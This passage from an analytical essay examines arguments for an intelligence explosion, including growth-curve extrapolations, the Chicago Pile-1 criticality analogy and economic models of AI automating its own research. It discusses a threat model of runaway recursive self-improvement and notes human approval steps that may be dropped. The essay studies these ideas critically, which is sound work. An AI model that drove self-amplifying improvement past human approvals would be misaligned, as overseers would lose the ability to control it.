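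Yudkowsky soon gave up the 1996 argument as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that the endless continuation of an eighteen-month doubling time was "not justified". He then argued that the Singularity needed no further progress in hardware. He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years, given a Manhattan Project and computing power equal to one human brain. Doing without a trend didn't make this a better forecast, since it rested on little more than his confidence in his own ability.

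Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. If machines only get faster, one with the ability of an ordinary engineer might do a century of ordinary engineering in an afternoon without becoming cleverer. Progress could take a long time if machines get cleverer but not faster. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes two years to build, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, or 98 years. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, all 49 fit into 4 years. A halt in hardware progress would therefore stop a speed explosion. It could slow an intelligence explosion by decades but would not prevent it.

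Even a speed explosion needs less than an exponential speed-up, as the quadratic version of Moravec's model showed in the previous section. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed an exponential speed-up because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the number of circuits together give a fourfold gain. But he soon called this assumption too optimistic and turned to weaker ones, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete.

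Four years later, Moravec (2003) looked for the exact border between the quadratic speed-up, which is enough to produce an infinity, and the linear one, which is not. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* shows that any power above 1 is enough, although the wait for the infinity grows as the power approaches 1. The speed explosion therefore needs research to keep yielding enough extra speed, and Moore's law is only the usual evidence that it will. Moore's law itself doesn't have to hold in calendar time.

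### Ten thousand years of growth

A much older trend supports a third kind of forecast. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that they began with the fact that exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two separate populations that each grow by 1% a year together also grow by 1% a year. But people copy each other's inventions, so a large population may grow faster than a small one. The best-fitting curve was a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

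The forecast had already failed by 2020, when the hyperbola implied more than 30 billion people and there were fewer than 8 billion.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this kind of growth in 1993. In his model, as Sandberg describes it, people live at subsistence level, so the population is always as large as technology can feed. More people means more inventors, and everyone can use each invention, so technology advances at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people, so the population's percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case p = 2 in the growth equation. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's example with computers. Kremer checked this against population estimates and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population.

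Between about 1960 and 1970, population growth stopped following the hyperbola. People had become richer, but they no longer had more children as their incomes rose. In the United States, according to Roodman, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Kremer's loop broke because more output no longer led to more people, even if more people still produce more ideas. Machines could replace the broken link, since in Solomonoff's model money buys researchers directly. But that would be a new loop rather than an extension of the old trend, and we can't tell from the old data how strong it would be.

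Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In his preferred model, the world economy doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The actual doubling time was about 15 years when he wrote, which he attributed to an unfinished transition. His model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

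Hanson then estimated that another jump of similar size, perhaps within a century, would produce an economy that doubles about every two weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time in days and described the evidence as weak. It consists of two jumps in the economy, plus an earlier one if the growth of animal brains counts as a mode.

Hanson's model is unusual in this group because growth within each mode doesn't accelerate. Someone in the farming era who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would have expected the next doubling to take another nine centuries. The growth rate later rose more than a hundredfold, but the rise was gradual, and in Hanson's model industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020. The model requires a past pattern of jumps, but not fast growth just before the next one.

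Roodman returned to the smooth curve with better statistics, fitting world output since 10,000 BC with a model in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks such as epidemics. He estimates that the growth rate rises with the 0.55th power of output (p = 1.55 in the growth equation), so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In the model, the median date for output to become infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Such a small probability is credible only to someone certain that the model has the right form, and Roodman himself says the outcome "seems crazy".

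The infinities in this literature depend heavily on the data and the method:

| Fit | What it extends | Date of the infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | World population over 2,000 years | 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson (the hyperbola he rejected) | World output over two million years | 2004 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Milestones in the history of the universe and of life | 2029 or 2027, depending on the list |
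| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |

Recent growth is too slow for Roodman's date. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. By the formula from the previous section, T = 1/(g(p − 1)), output would become infinite in 2047 only if it had been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Starting from the actual rate moves the date to about 2069, even if growth begins to accelerate at once. This is only a rough check, because it leaves out Roodman's random shocks. But output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman acknowledges that this conflicts with his model.

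Roodman thinks the steady growth is the real puzzle. In standard growth models, growth is steady only if the modeller assumes that some factor grows at a fixed rate. If every factor depends on the others, growth speeds up or collapses. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the accelerating curve. He takes his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a forecast of when the Singularity will happen. He considers AI the most likely cause of a great rise, and damage to natural resources a possible cause of collapse.

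The ancient data are also a problem. The economic historian Brad De Long derived his early output figures from population estimates, and those for before 10,000 BC were, in Hanson's words, "forty year old speculations from a single source". Hanson replaced them with estimates based partly on genetics. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, doubts that the figures for early history are reliable enough to show a smoothly rising growth rate. If they are not, the case for acceleration rests mostly on the Industrial Revolution, and a single acceleration is as consistent with Hanson's jumps as with a hyperbola.

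More recent work has not settled this. Bellina and colleagues again found good hyperbolic fits for population since the year 1000 and for economic output since 700. But they say the infinity appears only when a model treats time as continuous, which is a mathematical convenience. If the population changes in separate steps, it can grow explosively without becoming infinite at any finite date. They advise caution about predictions from such curves. The steady additions to productivity that Jones and colleagues found are a bigger problem for Roodman, because productivity growth would have to speed up sharply for his curve to resume.

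The argument from economic history is weakened more than the others when its trend fails. Kurzweil can still rely on Good's loop, and Solomonoff's machines could still become cleverer if they stopped becoming cheaper. When the hyperbola no longer fits, the economic argument has only the mechanism that was supposed to explain it. That mechanism requires more output to lead to more people, which it no longer does.

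### What the record can't reveal about the loop

Population and output have changed enormously over the past twelve thousand years, so in principle history contains evidence of how growth depends on them. The feedback argument instead depends on how the speed of AI research varies with the intelligence of the researchers. Until recently, all these researchers were human, and their intelligence hardly changed.

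Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, builds a model around this difference. In the model, AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to the intelligence of its engineers. As long as the engineers are people, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. When AI reaches the human level, it takes over the engineering, and its growth rate then rises with its own intelligence. In an example, machine intelligence starts at 1, human intelligence is 100, and machine intelligence doubles every 18 months until it reaches the human level. Machines catch up with people after ten years and become infinitely intelligent 2.2 years later.

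He also points out that the trend before the takeover can't show whether the growth rate really is proportional to the engineers' intelligence. It could depend on the logarithm or the square of their intelligence, or not depend on it at all, and a suitable constant would make each version fit the same past. Using his numbers, the four versions are identical for the first ten years and then separate:

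| How the growth rate depends on the engineers' intelligence | Time from human level to 100 times human level | When it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 years | never |
| On its logarithm | 6.9 years | never |
| In proportion | 2.1 years | 2.2 years after human level |
| On its square | 1.1 years | 1.1 years after human level |

If machines had improved a tenth as fast before the takeover, every duration in the table would be ten times as long, but the slower record would still fit all four rows equally well.

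## What does the comparison with a nuclear critical mass show?

A nuclear chain reaction is the best-known real process that dies away below a threshold and keeps growing above it. Yudkowsky borrows its wording for his strong claim about the intelligence explosion, that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement. The comparison first appeared fifteen years before Good's 1965 paper, in a discussion of how minds respond to ideas.

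### From Turing's minds to Fermi's pile

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He allowed that a person might inject an idea into a machine, which would respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile (an early term for a nuclear reactor) behaves the same way if it is too small. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

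Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

Turing offered no evidence for any of this and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". The passage also lacks the main feature of the argument by Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. In Good's argument, improvements to the mind itself multiply. A supercritical mind in Turing's sense has many ideas, but they need not make it any better at having ideas, just as someone could produce many theories about Shakespeare without becoming cleverer.

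In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) compared self-improving AI to a nuclear critical mass and suggested that an AI's abilities could leap upwards once it passed "some threshold of criticality". As a caution, he cited Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who said in 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Physicists then needed hours and weeks of laborious work to split a handful of nuclei, Yudkowsky wrote. Nine years later, a self-sustaining chain reaction was running in Chicago.

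The story is a fair warning against confident dismissals, but nuclear physics in 1933 was not just below a threshold. Experimenters had to break nuclei apart from outside, a few at a time, and they knew of no reaction that could set off further reactions. Many physicists believed that a large release of nuclear energy would require discovering a new phenomenon, and they were right. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found it in late 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and some of the atoms split. Slow progress before 1938 was a poor guide to the speed afterwards, but it also gave nobody a reason to expect the discovery, since many other fields were slow in 1933 and stayed slow.

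In the same chapter, Yudkowsky moved from Rutherford to a threshold that physicists could calculate. His example was the pile of graphite and uranium layers that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. He told the story again in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), which he wrote during a long online debate with Robin Hanson. There he wanted to show that repeating the same step in a perfectly regular cycle can still produce an abrupt change.

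### How the pile crossed the threshold

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by the graphite and impurities, and some split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Fermi's team could raise k by adding layers, because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. They could lower it by pushing in rods covered with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons.

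Below k = 1, every chain of fissions dies out. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, those lead to 810, and so on. But the pile never goes completely quiet, because uranium constantly releases a few neutrons on its own, and these start new chains. A chain that begins with one fission contains, on average,

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions. That is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99, and 1,000 if k is 0.999. New chains start at a steady rate and each has a limited length, so the pile settles at a steady level of activity. Halving the distance between k and 1 doubles that level. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a training handbook, k rises by half a percent, from 0.9901 to 0.9950, and the counter goes from 42 counts a second to 83.

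This explains what happened in the squash court on 2 December 1942. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), George Weil began to pull out the last control rod at 10:37 a.m. The neutron counters clicked faster and the recorder's pen climbed. Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the trace would rise to there and level off, which it did a few minutes later. Weil pulled the rod out a little further four more times before noon, and each time k moved closer to 1 and the activity rose to a new level, then levelled off. The team broke for lunch after an automatic safety rod, set to operate at too low a level, dropped into the pile.

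At about half past three, Fermi asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and told Arthur Compton that this time the trace "will not level off". With the rods fully out, k was about 1.0006, so each million fissions led to about 1,000,600 in the next generation. At that rate, activity doubles about every 1,155 generations, because 1.0006 to the power of 1,155 is about 2. Yudkowsky gives the doubling time as two minutes, so the average generation lasts about a tenth of a second.

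A tenth of a second is a long time for a generation of neutrons. Most neutrons leave the splitting atom at once, and in a typical reactor they cause the next fission within about 50 millionths of a second. But about 0.65% come from fragments of the split atom that decay later, after 12.5 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds, close to the figure for Chicago. Without them, a reactor with the same k would double its activity every 0.06 seconds. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, another training text, concludes that nobody could control such a reactor.

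The delayed neutrons also create a danger point slightly above k = 1. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that if k rises 0.65% above 1, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without waiting for the delayed ones, and the pile explodes. Fermi knew this and kept k well below that point. Activity grows only when k exceeds 1, and the generation time determines whether it doubles in minutes or in a fraction of a second.

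Accounts of the run differ. According to the Department of Energy, the pile operated for 28 minutes, and If Anyone Builds It calculates from this that there were fourteen doublings, a rise of about 16,000 times. The Nuclear Museum says that Fermi shut the pile down after less than five minutes. Fermi (1952) wrote in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out, which would halve the estimated generation time. The 16,000 figure is probably too high. By Fermi's conversion from foil readings to power, the pile already produced about three thousandths of a watt three layers before the end of construction, and the run stopped at about half a watt, less than 200 times as much.

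### What the approach revealed

Before k passed 1, activity in the pile settled at a constant level whenever the team stopped building, and it stayed there until someone added more bricks or moved a rod. Exponential growth began only above that threshold, and Fermi used it as his test. He computed the rate of rise several times on his slide rule, found that it was constant, and announced, "The curve is exponential." The pile therefore differs from the popular argument for the Singularity, which places the exponential curve before the threshold.

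Fermi had to check more than once because the two sides of the threshold look alike at first. According to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, activity takes longer to settle the closer k is to 1. Suppose that the activity in a pile has settled at k = 0.998 and that each generation lasts a tenth of a second. If an operator then raises k to 0.9994, the activity is 2.2 times as high after two minutes and 3.3 times as high after ten, and stays there. Raising k to 1.0006 instead makes it 5.6 times as high after two minutes and about 155 times as high after ten.

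The team could still measure the approach. Every night during construction, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by this activity, A. He knew that if k were exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile of the same material, A would grow in proportion to R² and the ratio would stay constant. In a pile that can reach the threshold, A grows faster than R² and without limit as k approaches 1, so the ratio falls to zero.

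| Layers built | Activity of the foil (counts a minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

A forecaster who knew nothing about neutrons could have found an exponential trend in the middle column, measured by layer rather than by day. Between layers 15 and 45, activity rose by about 12% a layer. If that trend had continued, the foil's activity would have been about 3,900 at layer 54, less than a third of the actual figure. The same trend would have predicted about 5,500 at layer 57, where the activity would in fact no longer settle at any level.

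The ratio in the last column does reveal the threshold, although the forecast is more accurate closer to it. A straight line through the ratios for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero between layers 47 and 48. The line for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and the line for layers 51 and 54 reaches it at about layer 56. Fermi also put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team built one more. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, he could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. Operators still use this kind of plot when they start a reactor.

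Theory told Fermi which quantity to plot, but he needed measurements of the growing pile to find the layer at which it would become critical. His team had already built and tested thirty piles that were too small to sustain a reaction, and had used such experiments to estimate k for different materials. Those estimates of k were too low. As Smyth reported in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the atomic bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for.

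A slow approach can therefore give precise warning if someone knows what to measure. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader named Tyrrell asked who in the debate had that kind of knowledge. Tyrrell thought that Hanson, with his economic model, was more like Fermi, who had used a powerful model to make a precise prediction, while Yudkowsky was like a bystander who warns that something unexpected might happen at layer 32. Another reader answered that Fermi had described a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events. This reader admitted that Yudkowsky had not produced a model with numbers either.

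Both readers had a point, because neither side had anything like Fermi's plot. If Anyone Builds It concedes that people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. It treats this as a reason for caution, since a team that piles up bricks without a theory finds the threshold by crossing it. That is a good reason to take a possible threshold seriously, but it is not evidence that one exists. (Yudkowsky later used the pile against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual approach.)

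### Where the comparison breaks down

Yudkowsky called the analogy "inexact" in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. The main reason, also found in that essay, is that improvements to an AI are all different, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over. Fissions are alike, so a physicist can measure k and calculate a smooth exponential rise. Yudkowsky suggested ignoring the differences between improvements and asking what the AI's average multiplication factor is. Researchers have since tried to estimate a similar number for AI research.

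An average is a good guide only while k stays roughly constant. It did in the pile, because a reaction of half a watt uses up almost no uranium, but AI research may use up its easiest ideas. Suppose that k starts at 1.2, well above the threshold, so that each round of improvements is 20% larger than the one before, but k falls by 1% with every round. The improvements grow for nineteen rounds, to nearly six times their original size, and then shrink until they fade out. Yudkowsky describes some discoveries, such as Newton's calculus, as insights that make many other problems easier to solve. Enough of those would raise k. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to a claim that such insights arrive fast enough to make up for the easy ideas being used up, and the physics of uranium can't show whether that is true.

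The speed of the pile does not carry over to AI either. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from 2013, argues that neutrons happen to have a very short generation time and that it is hardly reasonable to expect the same of AI. In its example, a machine in 2080, after eighty years of AI research, equals all the world's AI researchers combined. In its first year the machine adds one year's worth of progress to the eighty already made, a gain of 1.25%. Later gains build on earlier ones, so the process is above the threshold and growth is exponential, but the software still takes more than fifty years to double in quality.

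That estimate assumes the machine's hardware stays fixed. In the essay's model, ten times as much hardware makes research ten times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to between five and six years. But the objection is still right, because a process can be supercritical and slow, and nobody can work out the generation time of AI research from that of a reactor.

In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) looks for the equivalent of the late neutrons in AI development. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip plant takes three to four years, and some steps need a person's approval. He thinks these delays keep the loop slow enough for institutions to respond, but that they may not last, because researchers are building systems that improve while in use and competition gives companies a reason to drop the approvals. If the delays end, today's pace of AI development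 is no better a guide to the generation time than Fermi's two minutes.

The 2013 essay also objects to describing thinking as a burst of ideas that either dies out or grows exponentially. People who get stuck on a problem take time over it. A machine without an immediate insight could presumably fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search and keep making progress.

This is a good objection to Turing's picture of a mind that falls quiet, but a weaker one to the pile, because uranium keeps releasing neutrons on its own. Slow search and the work of human researchers can play the part of those neutrons. Suppose that together they supply a steady stream of improvements and that k is 0.9. By the formula 1/(1 − k), the total stream is then ten times as large as the part they supply. AI has made research ten times faster, but there is no explosion, and progress slows to a halt if the outside supply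 stops. At k = 0.99, research is a hundred times faster but still below the threshold for an explosion.

Conversely, crossing the threshold is not enough to produce an explosion in which the growth rate keeps rising. The doubling time of Fermi's pile stayed constant as its activity rose. This is ordinary exponential growth, like that of Felten's savings account, and corresponds to p = 1 in the growth equation. For the growth rate to rise, k has to keep increasing or each trip round the loop has to get shorter. Either could happen in Good's argument, since cleverer machines might find more improvements and faster machines might find them sooner. Neither happens with neutrons, because later generations are no better at splitting uranium than the first.

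The comparison still shows that a small change near a threshold can change the kind of behaviour as well as the amount. From 0.9994 to 1.0006, k rises by little more than a tenth of a percent. At the lower value, a stray neutron sets off a chain of about 1,700 fissions and the chain ends. At the higher value, activity keeps doubling until someone pushes in a rod or the pile destroys itself. An observer who had only seen piles at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would have seen steady activity at different levels, and nothing like the trace that Fermi watched that afternoon. In the same way, years of modest help from AI would be compatible with a runaway after one more modest gain. But Fermi knew that k depended on the size of the pile, the purity of its materials and the position of the cadmium, and the comparison doesn't identify the equivalent factors for AI research.

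## What would make AI research self-amplifying?

In AI research, k depends mainly on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds up the next improvement, but each discovery leaves harder ideas to find. Research amplifies itself when the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. Economists had an equation for this balance long before machines did any research, and many current models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

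### Machines in place of researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that they may duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide up the most valuable projects.

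The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress 52% faster. If their number stays constant, each doubling of technology takes 32% longer than the one before, so growth slows. In Ord's account, Jones attributed past exponential growth to a growing population, which better technology had made possible.

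AI could add researchers much more directly. Assume that machines can do research as well as people, and let A stand for how efficiently their software uses computing power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. With an amount C of computing power, total research labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

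If C stays constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent p.) Solomonoff described a similar feedback loop in 1985, with cheaper computers in place of more efficient software.

The ratio r also applies to human research. When technology grows at a constant percentage rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles r times each time research input doubles. Economists can therefore estimate r from historical data, provided that adding machine researchers has the same effect as adding human ones.

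In the table, λ is 0.6 and the software has just become twice as efficient, which doubles the amount of machine labour.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Speed-up from twice the labour | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Extra difficulty of further progress | 32% | 52% | 68% |
| Time to the next doubling | 13% shorter | unchanged | 11% longer |

The condition λ > β doesn't depend on how fast technology was growing before the machines took over, and r alone doesn't determine how long an explosion takes. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1. With growth of 20% a year at the threshold, the model reaches infinity after 25 years in the first case and 50 in the second.

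Below the threshold, r multiplies improvements from outside, just as k does in the pile. With r at 0.8, 1% more computing power eventually makes the software 0.8% more efficient. This provides 0.8% more labour, which makes the software another 0.64% more efficient, and so on, for a total gain of 4%. If a company in this position expands its stock of chips at a steady percentage rate, its software will improve four times as fast as the stock grows.

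Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of machine researchers who are no more intelligent than the first. Ord therefore calls this a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* partly accounts for this possibility by treating the returns from more capable AI separately from the returns from more efficient AI. In its model, an explosion again requires a measure of returns to be above 1.

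### Gains that get lost on the way

With L = CA, every gain in AI goes straight back into research. In a real company, some of it gets lost, because an AI's idea may fail in testing, wait for computing time or never make it into the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this loss in a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for diseases:

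R = χa/σ

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration, training and deployment.
- The frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly progress gets harder as research ability rises.

Burtsev measures research ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means AI can do the same tasks for about 1% less.

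If a = 3 and σ = 2, a rise of 0.01 could make later research 3% more productive, but it also makes further progress 2% harder. If half the gain survives (χ = 0.5), research becomes only 1.5% more productive, which doesn't make up for the added difficulty, and R is 0.75. If 80% survives (χ = 0.8), research becomes 2.4% more productive and R is 1.2. The AI is equally good in both cases, so a company could cross the threshold just by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces.

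AI wouldn't have to remove people from research to make it self-amplifying. Burtsev notes that χ can be high when people evaluate AI's work efficiently, and low when a highly autonomous system produces results that fail testing.

Jones's equation with machine researchers is a special case of this model. If a gain returns without delay, χa equals λ, σ equals β, and R equals r.

Burtsev finds that the threshold doesn't depend on the baseline speed of research, which comes from people, money and computing power. If a laboratory doubles that speed, the benefits of each improvement arrive twice as fast, but the easy ideas also run out twice as fast, so R stays the same.

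Speed does affect how soon anyone would notice that R had passed 1. Suppose R is 1.2, σ is 2, and an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research. At the starting speed in Burtsev's scenarios, where ability rises by about 0.04 a year, the effect of a small improvement grows by only 1.6% a year under his equation. If ability rises ten times as fast, the effect grows by 12% a year. It can never grow by more than 44% a year, because each cycle takes half a year and multiplies the effect by at most 1.2.

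Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that AI research has crossed the threshold. A laboratory with huge resources can make fast progress with R at 0.5, which is below the threshold, while another can be past the threshold and still make progress that looks ordinary.

This independence holds in what Burtsev calls his minimal model, but real laboratories may not behave like that. Computing power that speeds up research can also raise χ, for example by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas its AI proposes. Extra spending might then push R past 1 by raising χ, though higher speed alone would not be enough.

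### A self-amplifying phase can end

Past the threshold, research can still get harder until R falls below 1 again. Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which ability, x, starts at 0 and can never pass a frontier at 1. On this scale, he places broadly human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He sets σ at 2/(1 − x), so progress gets harder without limit as x approaches the frontier, and χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves.

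With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, as in the example above. By Burtsev's formulas, R passes 1 when ability reaches about 0.11, peaks at about 1.06, and drops below 1 again when ability reaches about 0.3, well before human-level AI. This phase is short and weak, but it still has a large effect because the ability gained during it remains.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
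|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All five scenarios start from the same ability and the same baseline speed. Even feedback that never comes near the threshold, as with a = 0.5, shortens the time from human-level AI to superintelligence by 19 years. Stronger feedback shortens this period much more than it shortens the time needed to reach human-level AI. Raising a from 3 to 15 cuts the time to human-level AI by a factor of about 3 and the time from there to superintelligence by a factor of 26.

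None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of AI researchers and other experts, and chose a, the frontier and the rise of χ to show different kinds of behaviour, because nobody has measured them directly. The fixed frontier is also a strong assumption, because a new architecture or theoretical insight could move it outwards, which would lower σ and might start another self-amplifying phase. Burtsev therefore treats the frontier as the limit of one research paradigm. Kurzweil says something similar about S-curves, but Burtsev doesn't assume that the next paradigm will arrive on time.

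### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Laboratories also learn from each other by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. An improvement at one laboratory can therefore make research at another more productive, and some of the benefit may later return to the first.

For example, suppose that each unit of improvement at laboratory A leads to a further 0.7 units at A and 0.4 at laboratory B, and vice versa. On its own, each laboratory is below the threshold, and its improvements die away. But together they turn 1 unit of improvement into 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of laboratories by putting these numbers into a matrix. The network crosses the threshold when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole network multiplies improvements, passes 1.

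He compares three such networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. The second is an open network of three laboratories, each below the threshold, that share a lot but put in 20% less effort. The third consists of rival blocs that put in 20% more effort but learn from each other slowly. The blocs reach human-level AI first, after about 9 years. The open network takes about 9.8 years but then needs only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence, compared with 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories. Burtsev invented these numbers too, but the result about the threshold doesn't depend on them. A regulator who found R below 1 inside every company could still miss a self-amplifying industry.

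### How close is the loop to the threshold?

Burtsev's a and χ are hard to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) independently derived a closely related condition from quantities that AI companies could report. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency affects its own progress directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and indirectly, through more capable AI that helps with the research. Progress accelerates without outside help if the elasticities for these two effects add up to more than 1. In Jones's equation with machine researchers, they are 1 − β and λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

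Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026). They also reject Good's "unquestionably", because ideas could become harder to find so quickly that research wouldn't speed up even if machines did all of it.

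Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three factors to estimate its strength: the returns to research (r), the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. The loop sustains itself if their product is above 1.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In past data, doubling the computing power used in training raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company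 would be past the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

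The conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% that the engineers' answers imply. But a METR survey of technical workers found that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling comes to 4% a point. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools rose a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth would lower r and raise the threshold.

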